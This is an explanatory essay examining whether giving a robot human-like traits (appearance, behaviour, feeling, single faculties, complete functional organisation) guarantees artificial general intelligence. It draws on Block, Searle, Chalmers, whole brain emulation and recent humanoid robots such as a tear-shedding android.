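# Does Reproducing Human-Like Traits in a Robot Produce Artificial General Intelligence?

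## The claim and its terms

Researchers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a machine that can perform well across a very wide range of cognitive tasks, unlike a chess program that cannot solve an algebra problem. Films and novels often portray such a machine as a robot that looks and acts like a person. This portrayal conflates human likeness with breadth of ability, and can lead people to infer that a robot with enough human traits must be generally intelligent. People can dispute whether that inference holds and whether relying on it confuses debate about AI.

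A recent robot shows why people might make this inference. At the 2026 Inclusion Conference in Shanghai, a demonstrator asked Yansyn-X2 to shed tears, and a few seconds later a tear rolled down its face. Engadget's *Humanoid robots are getting even creepier (this one can cry on command)* reports how the robot's maker, the Chinese firm Yanxi Technology, says it works. A program analyses the content and tone of the conversation to determine when an emotional response is appropriate. When it detects sad or empathetic language, it signals moving parts under the silicone face to form a sad expression. A separate system of tiny fluid channels then releases drops at the corners of the eyes. The robot can turn its head, follow people and gesture with its arms, but it cannot walk.

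The robot's tear shows very little about its intelligence. The mechanism consists of a movable face, a supply of liquid and a program that detects sad talk, and none of these bears on whether the robot could plan a journey or learn a trade. The harder case is an imagined successor that walks, talks on any subject and convinces everyone who meets it that it grieves. René Descartes considered something similar in the seventeenth century. Morioka (2023) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Philosophy* that Descartes, while discussing what an animal or a robot would need to be an intelligent being, imagined machines of human shape that moved just as people do.

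### Two separate claims

The sufficiency claim is that reproducing human-like traits in a machine guarantees that it has AGI. The distortion claim is that taking the sufficiency claim for granted misleads people who argue about AI. The distortion claim is about people rather than machines, so showing that one claim is true doesn't establish whether the other is.

Whether the sufficiency claim is true is a separate question from whether it misleads people. If the claim is false, it might still do no harm. A person could wrongly believe that a perfect android would be generally intelligent but base all her opinions about AI policy on evidence about software that has no face. If some version of the claim is true because a complete copy of a human mind would have general intelligence, it could still mislead. Someone who had never asked which human traits produce general intelligence could watch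 Yansyn-X2 cry and wrongly conclude that AGI had arrived.

Some complaints close to the distortion claim do not depend on sufficiency and could be right whatever a perfect replica of a person could do. The economist David D. Friedman, in Cato Unbound's *Don't Let the Robots Distract You* (2018), calls human-like robots a distraction from the much more pressing problems that general AI would bring. Angelica Lim, a computer scientist who formerly built software for SoftBank Robotics, worries that confusion about robots will cause irrational fears and keep people from benefiting from the technology.

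No single canonical text appears to set out the case against the sufficiency claim and join it to the distortion claim. The argument examined in the following sections is reconstructed from several authors who each supply a part of it, and it should not be credited to any of them. The closest published argument is in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024), which complains that much AI research fails to distinguish human intelligence from AGI, "conflating the two and complicating the discussion". This is close to both claims, but it is aimed at the research goal of replicating human intelligence, which is more sophisticated than inferring general intelligence from a robot's face or tears.

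### Five kinds of human-like trait

A human-like trait is any feature typical of humans. This definition is so broad that the sufficiency claim has no definite meaning until its defender specifies which traits the machine would have.

The most visible human-like trait is appearance. In November 2025, the Chinese carmaker Xpeng unveiled IRON, a humanoid (roughly human-shaped) robot with a flexible spine, artificial muscles and synthetic skin. Live Science's *Chinese company's new humanoid robot moves so smoothly* reports that IRON's movements were so lifelike that company representatives cut it open on stage to prove nobody was inside. Xpeng ruled out household chores for the immediate future because a humanoid could pose safety risks in a messy or unpredictable home. The company did not attribute this to limited intelligence, though coping with unpredictable surroundings is a large part of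 what one would want from a generally capable machine.

Outward behaviour is what a system does and says, such as a chatbot giving replies that pass for a person's. Early definitions of AI relied on this kind of trait. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, described the aim as making machines behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* objects that such definitions avoid the philosophical question of whether behaviour that indicates intelligence in humans also indicates it in machines. The philosopher Ned Block gave a reason to doubt that it does in 1981. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025), he argued that a system could produce human-like outputs without any genuine cognitive processing.

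Feeling and consciousness are also distinct from behaviour. A machine might plead to stay on without dreading being switched off, and Yansyn-X2's tear counts as behaviour. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) define sentience as the capacity for subjective experience, including pleasure and distress. They define consciousness more broadly, to include the way information becomes available for reasoning and report. Rakover (2023) argues in *Is a Conscious Robot a Scientific Hypothesis or Just a Faith?* that a robot could imitate human behaviour perfectly without being conscious. Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* concedes that a robot as smart as a human would not have to be conscious, and identifies the difficulty as learning something and then applying it to completely different problems.

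A single cognitive faculty is one component of the mind, such as language in a program that only translates. Dietrich and colleagues cite Kevin Laland and Amanda Seed's list of five prominent aspects of human intelligence: memory for the past and planning for the future, the invention and use of tools, problem solving in many domains, social cognition, and language. Problem solving in many domains is already most of what people mean by general intelligence, so a machine with that trait would qualify almost by definition. The claim is therefore interesting only for faculties that do not already include generality.

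The last trait is complete functional organisation, the whole pattern of causes and effects that links a system's inputs, internal states and outputs, whatever the system is made of. The example is a computer simulation of one person's brain in which each state leads to the next exactly as in the original. It has to be hypothetical because nobody knows how to build one. Dietrich and colleagues point out that researchers do not know how human intelligence works, either as a set of procedures or as activity in neurons. The example still matters a great deal to the argument, because such a machine would do everything the person's mind does, and denying it general intelligence is far harder than denying it to a robot with realistic skin.

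### What counts as general intelligence

The other half of the claim, AGI, is no more settled. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that few people agree on what AGI is. Proposed definitions differ on how wide a range of tasks a machine must handle and how well it must handle them. Most fall into two groups.

One family of AGI definitions measures machines against people. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether a machine could go into an average American home and make a cup of coffee. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind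 proposed a scale running from no AI to superhuman performance. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), whose taxonomy covers all of these proposals, notes that they disagree about whether a machine needs a body, since the coffee test requires one and the DeepMind levels leave out physical tasks.

The other family defines intelligence without reference to people. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they also expressed this idea as a mathematical formula. Dietrich and colleagues describe an ideal general intelligence as a system that can solve any problem it recognises as a problem, within the limits of its resources and of what is computable. Real systems would fall short of that ideal by different amounts, so on this view general intelligence comes in degrees.

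The choice between families of definitions changes what must be shown to support the sufficiency claim. If the bar is human performance, a machine that copied a person completely comes close to passing automatically. OpenAI's wording is an exception because it requires outperforming humans, and an exact copy would only match the person copied. If the bar is success across many environments, a copy of a human passes only if humans do.

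Some researchers define AGI in a third way, by its inner workings, and reserve the term for machines whose cognitive processes resemble human ones. A machine with a sufficiently human-like mind would then be AGI by definition. The sufficiency claim would be true, but we would learn nothing from it about what the machine could do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give a good reason to resist this definition. Whether human-like processes are needed for human-like results is an empirical question, which a definition should not settle in advance. Even Subasioglu and Subasioglu, who favour a process-based view and propose a five-level scale of machine architectures inspired by human cognition, leave open whether reaching the top level would be enough for what they call true intelligence.

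### Human-like and human-level

A human-like system works or behaves as humans do, while a human-level system performs as well as humans do, by any method. A program that solves mathematics problems correctly by methods no mathematician would use is human-level at that task without being human-like. A program that makes typically human mistakes and hesitates where people hesitate can be human-like even if it scores worse than people do. Both examples follow Ying and colleagues. Subasioglu and Subasioglu call the two properties "logically independent" and blame part of the confusion in the AGI debate on people using the words interchangeably.

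Ying and colleagues took 30 items from each of nine widely used AI tests of social and common-sense judgement, on matters such as irony, dark humour and moral permissibility, and collected 2,685 responses to them from 117 people. On average, participants agreed with the test's official answer 69.7% of the time. When they judged whether a remark was supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A program that always gave the official answer would outscore the participants without responding as they do. Ying and colleagues conclude that the official answers are a poor standard for judging human-likeness, which seems right for subjective questions like these. A perfect score on such a test would therefore also be weak evidence of superior judgement.

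A machine can be human-like at one level of description and not at another. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and the physical machinery that carries them out. A program might reach the same moral verdicts as a person while using quite different internal representations and running on chips instead of neurons. Ying and colleagues could count that program as human-like because they define human-likeness by behaviour, but Subasioglu and Subasioglu could not, because they define it by process. Two people may therefore agree on how a machine works and behaves but disagree about whether it has human-like traits.

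### Sufficient and necessary

A condition is sufficient for a result if it guarantees the result, and necessary if the result cannot occur without it. Being a square is sufficient for having four sides but not necessary, since other shapes have four sides. Fuel is necessary for a petrol car to run but not sufficient, since the engine may be broken.

Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, two early proponents of AGI research, held in 2007 that the ability to engage in dialogue is a sufficient criterion for AGI but not a necessary one, so a machine that converses as people do would qualify, but one that cannot converse might still be generally intelligent. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) treats fluent dialogue as necessary and bases its whole case on the inference that if no machine can master dialogue, AGI is impossible. Pennachin and Goertzel could accept that machines will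 never converse fluently and still reject the conclusion that AGI is impossible.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) observes that aeroplanes fly without replicating birds and that cars took over much of the work of horses without reproducing their physiology. These cases show that likeness is not necessary for performance, but they do not show whether it is sufficient. A counterexample to sufficiency would be likeness without performance, such as a feathered model bird that cannot fly. People who dismiss a powerful program because it has no face or body assume that human-likeness is necessary for intelligence. This differs from the mistake of thinking a robot is intelligent because it cries, which assumes that likeness is sufficient.

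### Three strengths of "necessarily"

The claim that a machine with human-like traits is *necessarily* generally intelligent can mean at least three things, and refuting them takes different kinds of counterexample.

The strongest reading of the claim is that it is true by logic or by the meaning of its words, as "every bachelor is unmarried" is, so denying it would be a contradiction. A coherent description of a human-like machine without general intelligence would refute the claim on this reading, even if no such machine could ever exist.

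On a weaker reading, the statement is true in every possible world, that is, in every complete way things could have been. The usual example is that water is H₂O. Chemists had to discover this because it does not follow from the meaning of the word "water", but many philosophers hold that nothing in any possible world could be water without being H₂O. If human-like traits and general intelligence were linked in this way, a coherent-sounding story about a machine with the traits but without general intelligence would not refute the link, just as a story about water made of something else does not refute the claim that water is H₂O. The objector would have to show that such a machine is possible.

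Necessity given the laws of nature is the weakest of the three. For example, the laws of nature rule out signals faster than light, but a universe with other laws could allow them without contradiction. On this reading, the sufficiency claim is only that nobody in this universe could build a machine with the traits but without the intelligence. A counterexample must be possible under the laws of nature, and an actual robot would qualify. It would also refute both stronger readings, since whatever holds by meaning or in every possible world also holds in this one. A machine that is merely imaginable refutes only the reading on which the claim is true by meaning.

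In ordinary speech, "must" is often weaker than any of these. Someone who sees a robot cry and says it must be clever usually means that it probably is. The speaker is treating the tears as evidence of intelligence rather than a guarantee, so one crying but stupid robot would not prove the speaker wrong. That would require a record of how often crying and intelligence occur together.

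## The argument that human-like traits do not guarantee general intelligence

The case against the sufficiency claim rests on a difference between what a machine can do and what it resembles. It runs as follows:

1. General intelligence is a capacity to succeed across a wide range of tasks.
2. Human-like traits are features of one kind of creature.
3. A machine could have those features without that capacity.
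4. So building human-like traits into a machine guarantees nothing about its general intelligence.

The conclusion follows from the third line alone, because if a machine could have human-like traits without general intelligence, the traits don't guarantee it. Anyone who believes the traits are sufficient will therefore reject that line. The first two lines make it plausible, but only examples can establish it, and each kind of trait needs its own examples, because a machine with a human face and no general intelligence is not evidence about a machine with human feelings.

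A machine has the "capacity" that general intelligence requires if, as it stands, it would succeed at many kinds of task given working inputs and outputs and a reason to try. Dietrich and colleagues point out that if general intelligence meant being able to compute anything computable, within the limits of one's resources, a laptop would count as an AGI. A laptop might run a generally intelligent program if somebody wrote one, but it does not have that ability now. Requiring visible success would be too strict, since a paralysed person can be intelligent without being able to show it. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), deals with such cases by asking what a system would do if its inputs, outputs and motives were in working order.

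Human-like traits are specific to one kind of creature, and the clearest examples are traits that do people no good. Psychologists have described more than 200 cognitive biases, according to Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021) in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*. One is anchoring, in which information a person already has pulls a later judgement towards it. A machine that reproduced anchoring would be more human-like and often less accurate. Korteling and colleagues also object to definitions of AGI that require likeness to humans, because other animals behave in complex and intelligent ways that look nothing like human thinking. Their definition, like Legg and Hutter's, does not refer to people.

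### The weak and strong premises

People who say that human-likeness and general intelligence are different may hold either a weak or a strong premise. The weak premise is that they are distinct properties, so one can describe how a machine resembles people without saying how much it can do. The strong premise is that machine intelligence differs in kind from the human mind.

Korteling and colleagues expect AI systems to have "fundamentally different cognitive qualities and abilities" from living creatures because digital machines and brains run on different physical foundations, though they limit this claim to the present and the foreseeable future. In *Genes, affect, and reason*, Moss (2016) argues that human intelligence depends on feelings that evolved to serve survival and reproduction, and that robots without genes or biological bodies will never have the goals and values that go with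 human intelligence.

The weak premise supports the modest conclusion that human-like traits do not imply general intelligence by definition alone, unless the definition already requires human-like processes. Under any other definition, the inference needs a further reason connecting the two.

The strong premise, that machines can never have human-like traits, does less damage to the sufficiency claim than a weaker premise would. If no machine can have these traits, no machine can have them while lacking general intelligence, so the sufficiency claim can have no counterexample. The strong premise does support the claim that human-like traits are not necessary, because if machines become generally intelligent, they may do so without resembling us. Moss accepts this, since he expects people to benefit from robots' "general intelligence and expertise" even though the robots will not think as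 people do.

A difference in kind also does not show that a machine is unintelligent. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy. Psychologists from the two planets then discover that Martian minds work by quite different mechanisms from ours. Block seems plainly right that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent.

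### The water objection

The main logical objection to the argument is that two concepts can differ even when it is impossible to have what one refers to without the other, as with water and H₂O. Likewise, some human-like trait and general intelligence might be different concepts even though no engineer could build one without the other.

Two properties can also be linked by a law of nature without being the same property. Metals that conduct electricity well generally conduct heat well too, because the same electrons carry both. If the only way to build some human-like trait were to build machinery that also produced general intelligence, the sufficiency claim would be true of that trait in this universe, even if we could imagine a universe where it was false. So the weak premise alone does not refute a sufficiency claim about the laws of nature. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) makes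 a similar point in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, writing that whether consciousness and intelligence look independent depends on whether one is asking about logic, the laws of nature or systems that actually exist.

The objection leaves a possibility open but gives no reason to believe it. Chemists had evidence that water is H₂O, and a defender of the sufficiency claim needs comparable evidence for the trait she has in mind. The comparison can also count against her claim. Block, drawing on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, notes that something can look like a standard example of a kind without belonging to it, as iron pyrites looks like gold. If "intelligent" works the way "gold" does, a machine could pass every ordinary test for intelligence without being intelligent.

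Where conceptual analysis cannot settle whether a human-like trait guarantees general intelligence, an existing or buildable robot that has the trait but lacks general intelligence would settle it. The strength of such examples varies greatly from trait to trait.

### Appearance

Suppose an android looks exactly like a person, and an operator in the next room watches through its cameras, moves its arms and speaks through its mouth. Visitors who talk to it are sure they have met someone intelligent, but the intelligence is the operator's. When the operator goes home, the android looks the same but can no longer answer a question. Engineers could build such a machine, so it refutes the claim that a human-like appearance is sufficient for general intelligence on every reading of "necessarily", including the one about the laws of nature.

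The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* observes that a person who followed detailed instructions over the phone would be showing the caller's intelligence. By the same reasoning, the android showed its operator's intelligence rather than its own. The essay therefore requires that whatever lets a robot act well in unexpected circumstances be inside it, though the robot may look things up as people do. In Block's example of how misleading borrowed performance can be, Jones plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, a trick he found in a comic book. To prevent the same confusion about robots, Lim wants a rule that any robot a human controls at all times must carry a label saying so.

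Few people would claim that a human-like appearance is enough for general intelligence after considering the operator. Appearance may do little to create even the impression of intelligence. When the National Humanities Center's essay called the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO strikingly smart, a commenter pointed out that the robot was played by an actor in a suit. The essay's author replied that he hadn't known how the film-makers did it, and that the character had seemed smart because of what it said and did.

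### Behaviour

A program can also behave convincingly for a short time without general intelligence, as Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA did in the 1960s. ELIZA could only imitate a psychiatrist, which it did by looking for key words. Told "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when the speaker thought of her father. When it found no key word, it could bring back an earlier remark or use a stock reply. Block says the program had two hundred lines of code and recalls that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

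The interesting claim concerns behaviour that holds up however long and hard it is tested. It is modelled on Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Because judges can be gullible, Block removes them from the definition. His improved version, which he goes on to attack, counts a system as intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

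Block's counterexample is a machine that looks up every reply. *GAZP vs. GLUT* illustrates lookup, an ordinary programming technique, with a program that multiplies two whole numbers from 1 to 100. The program can do the multiplication each time, or it can look up the answer in a table of all 10,000 answers. Block applies this to conversation. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one party's contributions all make sense. To keep the personality consistent, they might write the replies that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the person types again, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth.

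The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of it and wrote it down in advance. Unlike the android, the machine has no operator who hears the question, so the capacity to answer belongs to the machine itself. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

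Nobody could build it. Take a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a single string with 20 positions, any of which can hold any word. The number of possible strings is 10,000 multiplied by itself until there are 20 factors:

(10⁴)²⁰ = 10⁸⁰

That is roughly the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. The programmers could leave out most of the strings, which are gibberish, but 20 words make only one sentence of a conversation. Block assumes, arbitrarily by his own account, that 10¹⁵ sentences of 20 words are meaningful and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports Drew McDermott's estimate that a table covering 50 exchanges would need about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries.

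Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is a fair reply to anyone who holds that sensible conversation guarantees intelligence by definition, but it does not answer the claim that it does so under the laws of nature. Block also tries to show that the machine could exist under those laws, but his suggestions are not convincing. One is that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, which would allow unlimited storage in a small space. Another is to restrict the test to Basic English, a simplified English of 850 words. That would still leave about 4 × 10⁵⁸ strings of 20 words, and he admits that such savings only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

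One could then argue that if physics rules out the table, anything in this universe that converses as people do must be doing something cleverer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this argument natural but notes that ruling out one way of faking intelligence does not rule out all the others. Shieber describes the resulting discomfort in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. Most philosophers think that passing the test is not sufficient for intelligence, yet refusing to call a machine intelligent after it passed a full version would look like mere stubbornness.

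McDermott raises a different difficulty in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014). He argues that the table must not come from thinking beings who act out replies to every possible input. This rules out the programmers, to whom Block attributes the machine's apparent intelligence. Block does allow that the entries could logically have arisen by chance, in which case nobody thought of the pun. It is harder to say whether that machine would be as stupid as a toaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it might deserve some credit for processing information and producing the right behaviour.

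A larger problem is that Block's machine does not fit the argument people would like to use it for. By "intelligence" Block means something like having thought or reason, whereas the argument against the sufficiency claim defines general intelligence as a capacity to succeed. Block extends his example to a robot, arguing that even the senses can register only finitely many different inputs in a finite time. Programmers could in principle list all of them, and the robot would act as intelligently as a person in every situation. It would then succeed at everything the person succeeds at, so by the capacity definition it would have as much general intelligence as the person, whatever is going on inside it.

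This robot therefore counts against the sufficiency claim only if general intelligence is redefined to require that success come about in the right way. Under the existing definition, behaving as a person would in every situation a person could face guarantees human-level ability. Critics can concede this without giving up much, since such behaviour includes doing every task the person can do. The part of the claim that people are tempted to believe is about a sample of behaviour, such as an hour of good conversation or crying at the right moment. ELIZA is a better counterexample to that part than Block's machine because ELIZA was actually built.

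### Feeling

The word "sensor" can wrongly suggest that a robot feels what it detects. The National Humanities Center essay uses a thermostat to separate detecting from sensing. When a house cools, a metal coil in the thermostat contracts and closes a circuit, which turns on the heating, but nobody supposes that the thermostat feels cold. Similarly, a robot needs microphones, cameras and pressure-sensitive skin to act in the world, but it could have all of them without having a single sensation. Giving it sensations would be a further project, and the essay's best suggestion is to reproduce in electronics the patterns of activity that occur in our neurons when we feel something.

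Moss makes a similar complaint about artificial emotions, which he calls affect "in name only". His main example is Kismet, a robot that Cynthia Breazeal and Rodney Brooks gave functional versions of disgust, fear, anger and other emotions. They treated disgust as withdrawal from something repellent, and Kismet showed it by signalling that it rejected an unwanted stimulus. Moss replies that human disgust evolved to stop people from swallowing toxins and involves nausea and gagging, whereas Kismet has no digestive system. A robot whose job was to clean up animal waste would have to approach it, and people would value the robot because it was not disgusted. Breazeal and Brooks never claimed that Kismet's emotions were indistinguishable from a person's, but they said the emotions were not fake, because they help the robot cope with an unpredictable environment as natural emotions help animals.

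Even if Moss is right, he has not refuted the claim that human-like traits are sufficient for general intelligence. He describes a robot without the trait, and a counterexample needs a machine that has the trait but lacks general intelligence. He and the National Humanities Center's essay do show that the inference from feeling to intelligence often starts from the false premise that the robot feels something. Someone who sees a robot grimace and infers that it feels disgust, and therefore that it must be intelligent, is already mistaken in the first inference.

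A true counterexample would be a machine that feels but can do very little, and nobody can point to one. Seth's definitions at least show what it would be like, since he defines intelligence by what a system can do and consciousness by whether there is something it is like to be that system. He writes that it probably feels like something to be a bat. A bat cannot follow an argument or learn a trade, so if bats do have experiences, experience does not give animals anything like the human range of abilities. It would be odd if experience gave a machine that range.

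Seth goes further than the weak premise. He thinks it plausible that consciousness and intelligence are independent under the laws of nature as well as in logic, though he offers this as a judgement and does not argue for it at length. He also thinks that the two do not seem independent in practice. He gives the example of regret, which, unlike simple disappointment, plausibly requires the ability to reason about the consequences of actions and choose between competing plans. The philosopher Andrew Melnyk made a related point in a comment on the National Humanities Center's essay, which had imagined robots capable of remorse and wounded pride. He suggested that a robot might need to think about its own past and future, or about what others think of it, to have such emotions.

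These feelings give the sufficiency claim its strongest support. A machine that truly felt remorse could not be as limited as a thermostat, but it would still be a long way from general intelligence, since a person can feel deep remorse and be bad at most of what she tries. Remorse requires reasoning about oneself and other people, which does not guarantee competence at engineering or medicine.

General intelligence may still depend on some human-like traits. Moss reports a common view among AI researchers that a robot without something like emotions would be overwhelmed by possibilities, because it could not quickly tell which of countless facts and actions mattered. He thinks that a purely calculating robot could not manage a playground full of excited children, which seems to conflict with the general intelligence he grants to robots elsewhere. If the researchers are right, something that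 functions like emotion is necessary for general intelligence, or at least very useful, but that would not make it sufficient.

Whether machines can feel at all is a separate dispute. Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. If so, no conventional computer will ever feel anything, and the claim that feeling is sufficient for general intelligence can never be tested in one. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth appeals to may not be unique to living things.

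### A single faculty

Memory can work well without other human faculties, so it does not bring general intelligence on its own. Block mentions a mnemonist with an extraordinary memory, studied by the psychologist Alexander Luria. Block suggests that a person with such a memory but very little understanding could carry on a brilliant philosophical conversation if a team of philosophers supplied the lines in advance. An everyday example is a computer that stores a library but cannot summarise a page of it.

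However, faculties may depend on one another. Using language well in every conversation takes memory, knowledge of the world and some grasp of what other people want, so a machine with full human language ability might need many other human faculties too. The broader the trait, the harder it is to imagine a machine that has it but lacks general intelligence, and a complete copy of the mind's functional organisation would include all of the mind's faculties.

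## The reply that a complete copy of human abilities would suffice

A defender of the sufficiency claim can stop relying on faces, tears and single faculties and argue from one trait, the complete functional organisation of a competent adult. Such an adult can hold down a job, find her way around a strange city and learn a new language because of how her perceptions, memories and aims act on one another and, ultimately, on her muscles. If a machine's states acted on one another in the same way, it would respond to any situation as she would, so it could do what she can do.

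A complete copy would also have her ability to learn, because functional organisation includes how each experience changes later responses. If the copy took up the violin, it would improve about as fast as she would. A machine that held everything she knew one afternoon but never changed again would not be a complete copy.

The person copied has to be a competent adult, because a perfect copy of a newborn or of someone with advanced dementia would have the same limits. The argument also sets aside definitions of AGI so demanding that no human meets them. If AGI requires no more than the original person can do, a complete copy qualifies by definition, since a machine that failed where that person would succeed would not be a complete copy. The objection that Block's machine only looks up its answers doesn't apply to the copy, because it arrives at its answers as a person does.

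This reply would be of little interest if a complete copy of human abilities were impossible, so much of the debate is about how someone might make one.

### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

The most literal proposal is to copy a particular person's brain in software. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish this from ordinary simulation. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes and effects that produce them. The work has three stages:

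1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve the brain, cut it into manageable pieces and image each piece finely enough to show the connections between neurons. They have to keep track of which fibre on one side of a cut continues on the other.
2. **Model.** Software removes noise and distortion from the images, traces the cells, identifies their types and estimates how strongly each affects its neighbours. The results go into a database of the brain's parts.
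3. **Run.** A computer applies rules for how each part responds to the parts around it, over and over, and exchanges signals with a simulated body.

The emulation would not match the original thought for thought, because brains are noisy and small disturbances can grow. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that it behave as the original might have with the same noise.

They also list levels of success. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of typical human behaviour and can learn whatever people can learn. An individual emulation also keeps most of one person's memories and skills. A higher level is an emulation that could fill a social role, for example by performing all the tasks of a human job. They say it isn't obvious how far success at the lower levels would lead to success at this one. Part of the gap is social, since an emulated accountant would need clients who accept her.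 It is hard to see what else she would lack if she had kept her skills and her ability to learn.

Sandberg and Bostrom state their assumptions, which include computability and scale separation. Computability means that a computer can calculate everything in the brain's activity that affects behaviour. Scale separation means that below some level of detail, the finer workings make no difference. A computer has such a level, because its logic does not depend on the exact currents in its circuits, but a turbulent fluid has none. It is uncertain whether the brain has one, and experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating single neurons. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind their report, most participants thought that an emulation would need a level of detail between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Two suspected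 that it might need to go down to the structure and position of protein complexes, at least at first.

The remaining assumptions are that scientists can understand the smallest parts well enough to model them, that a computer can be large enough to run the result, that most of the body can be left out, and that nobody needs to understand how the whole brain works. Dietrich and colleagues reject the last assumption, objecting that people could not replicate such a complex system without knowing how it works. They also doubt that anyone could build a human-level intelligence first and find out afterwards why it was intelligent. Sandberg and Bostrom reply in effect that copying takes less knowledge than explaining. Someone building an emulation needs to know how each part responds to its neighbours, but not why the arrangement produces thought. They concede that researchers would need some knowledge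 of the brain's larger workings to tell which data matter and to test the result. That concession seems right, and it leaves the two sides disagreeing about how much understanding is needed.

*The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, by Bishop, draws on the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose's argument that human mathematical insight is not computable. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mechanical rules for proving statements of basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose holds that human mathematicians can see that this statement is true, so their insight cannot come from following such rules. A standard reply is that they can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody could know that about rules as complicated as those of a whole human mind. Bishop notes that critics have extensively attacked arguments of this kind.

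If Penrose were right, a digital emulation would lack some human mathematical ability. It would therefore be an incomplete copy, not a counterexample to the claim that a complete copy would be generally intelligent. Likewise, if the other assumptions are false, nobody can build a complete copy in this way, but the claim is about whether such a copy would be generally intelligent if somebody did build it.

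### Replacing neurons one at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), imagines reaching a complete copy gradually, with no scan of the whole brain:

1. Surgeons replace one neuron in a living person's brain with a silicon chip. The chip picks up the electrical and chemical signals that the neuron would have received, works out how the neuron would have responded, and sends the same signals on.
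2. The neighbouring neurons receive what they would have received anyway, so they carry on as before, and so does the person.
3. The surgeons replace a second neuron, then a third. At no stage do the muscles receive different instructions.
4. In the end the skull contains only chips, and the person talks, works and learns as before.

If each step is possible, the finished machine has the original's abilities. Chalmers also argues that the person's experience would survive. Otherwise, it would either vanish at a single step or fade gradually. If it vanished at a single step, one neuron among billions would make the difference between a full inner life and none. To illustrate fading, Chalmers imagines Joe, who is partway through the process and watching a basketball game. Joe has only a faint pinkish experience of the players' bright red uniforms, yet he sincerely insists that they look bright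 red to him. He reasons perfectly well but is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds both outcomes so implausible that he concludes the experience would remain.

The argument about ability requires a chip that does everything a neuron does to the cells around it. Besides passing on electrical pulses, neurons strengthen and weaken their connections, grow new ones and release chemicals that drift to distant cells. A person whose chips only passed on pulses could talk but not learn. Gradual replacement therefore assumes, as emulation does, that a computer can calculate what the parts do and that detail below some level doesn't matter. It does not need a simulated body, because the person keeps her own.

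The argument about experience depends on an extra premise, that a rational person could not be so thoroughly mistaken about her own experience. Bishop rejects the argument's conclusion. He argues that one could match the successive states of any ordinary object, such as a cup of tea, to the states a program goes through on a particular run. If going through those states were enough for sensation, the tea would have sensations too, which he thinks is absurd. Chalmers, among others, has criticized this line of argument. Even if Bishop is right, he has shown only that the chips might feel nothing, and the person with the chips would still do her job.

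### The Chinese room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) contains the most famous objection to the idea that running the right program is enough for a mind. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a set of rules in English. People outside pass in a story and questions about it, both written in Chinese. He uses the rules to choose which Chinese characters to hand back, identifying them only by their shapes. His answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he has no idea what the story is about or even that it is a story. A computer running the same program would do only what he does, so Searle concludes that it would not understand Chinese either. Bishop compares the computer to a small child who laughs at a joke she doesn't understand.

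Many people respond that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and walk out of the room, and still not understand a word.

Two other replies bring the example closer to a complete human copy. According to the robot reply, the room lacks understanding because its symbols have no connection with the world. The proposed remedy is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it can see hamburgers as well as process the word for them. Searle answers that he could be inside the robot instead. Some of the characters he receives would then come from the camera, and some of those he hands out would move the legs, but he wouldn't know this and would still only be matching shapes. He adds that anyone who makes this reply already accepts that handling symbols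 is not enough for understanding, since they also require a causal connection with the outside world.

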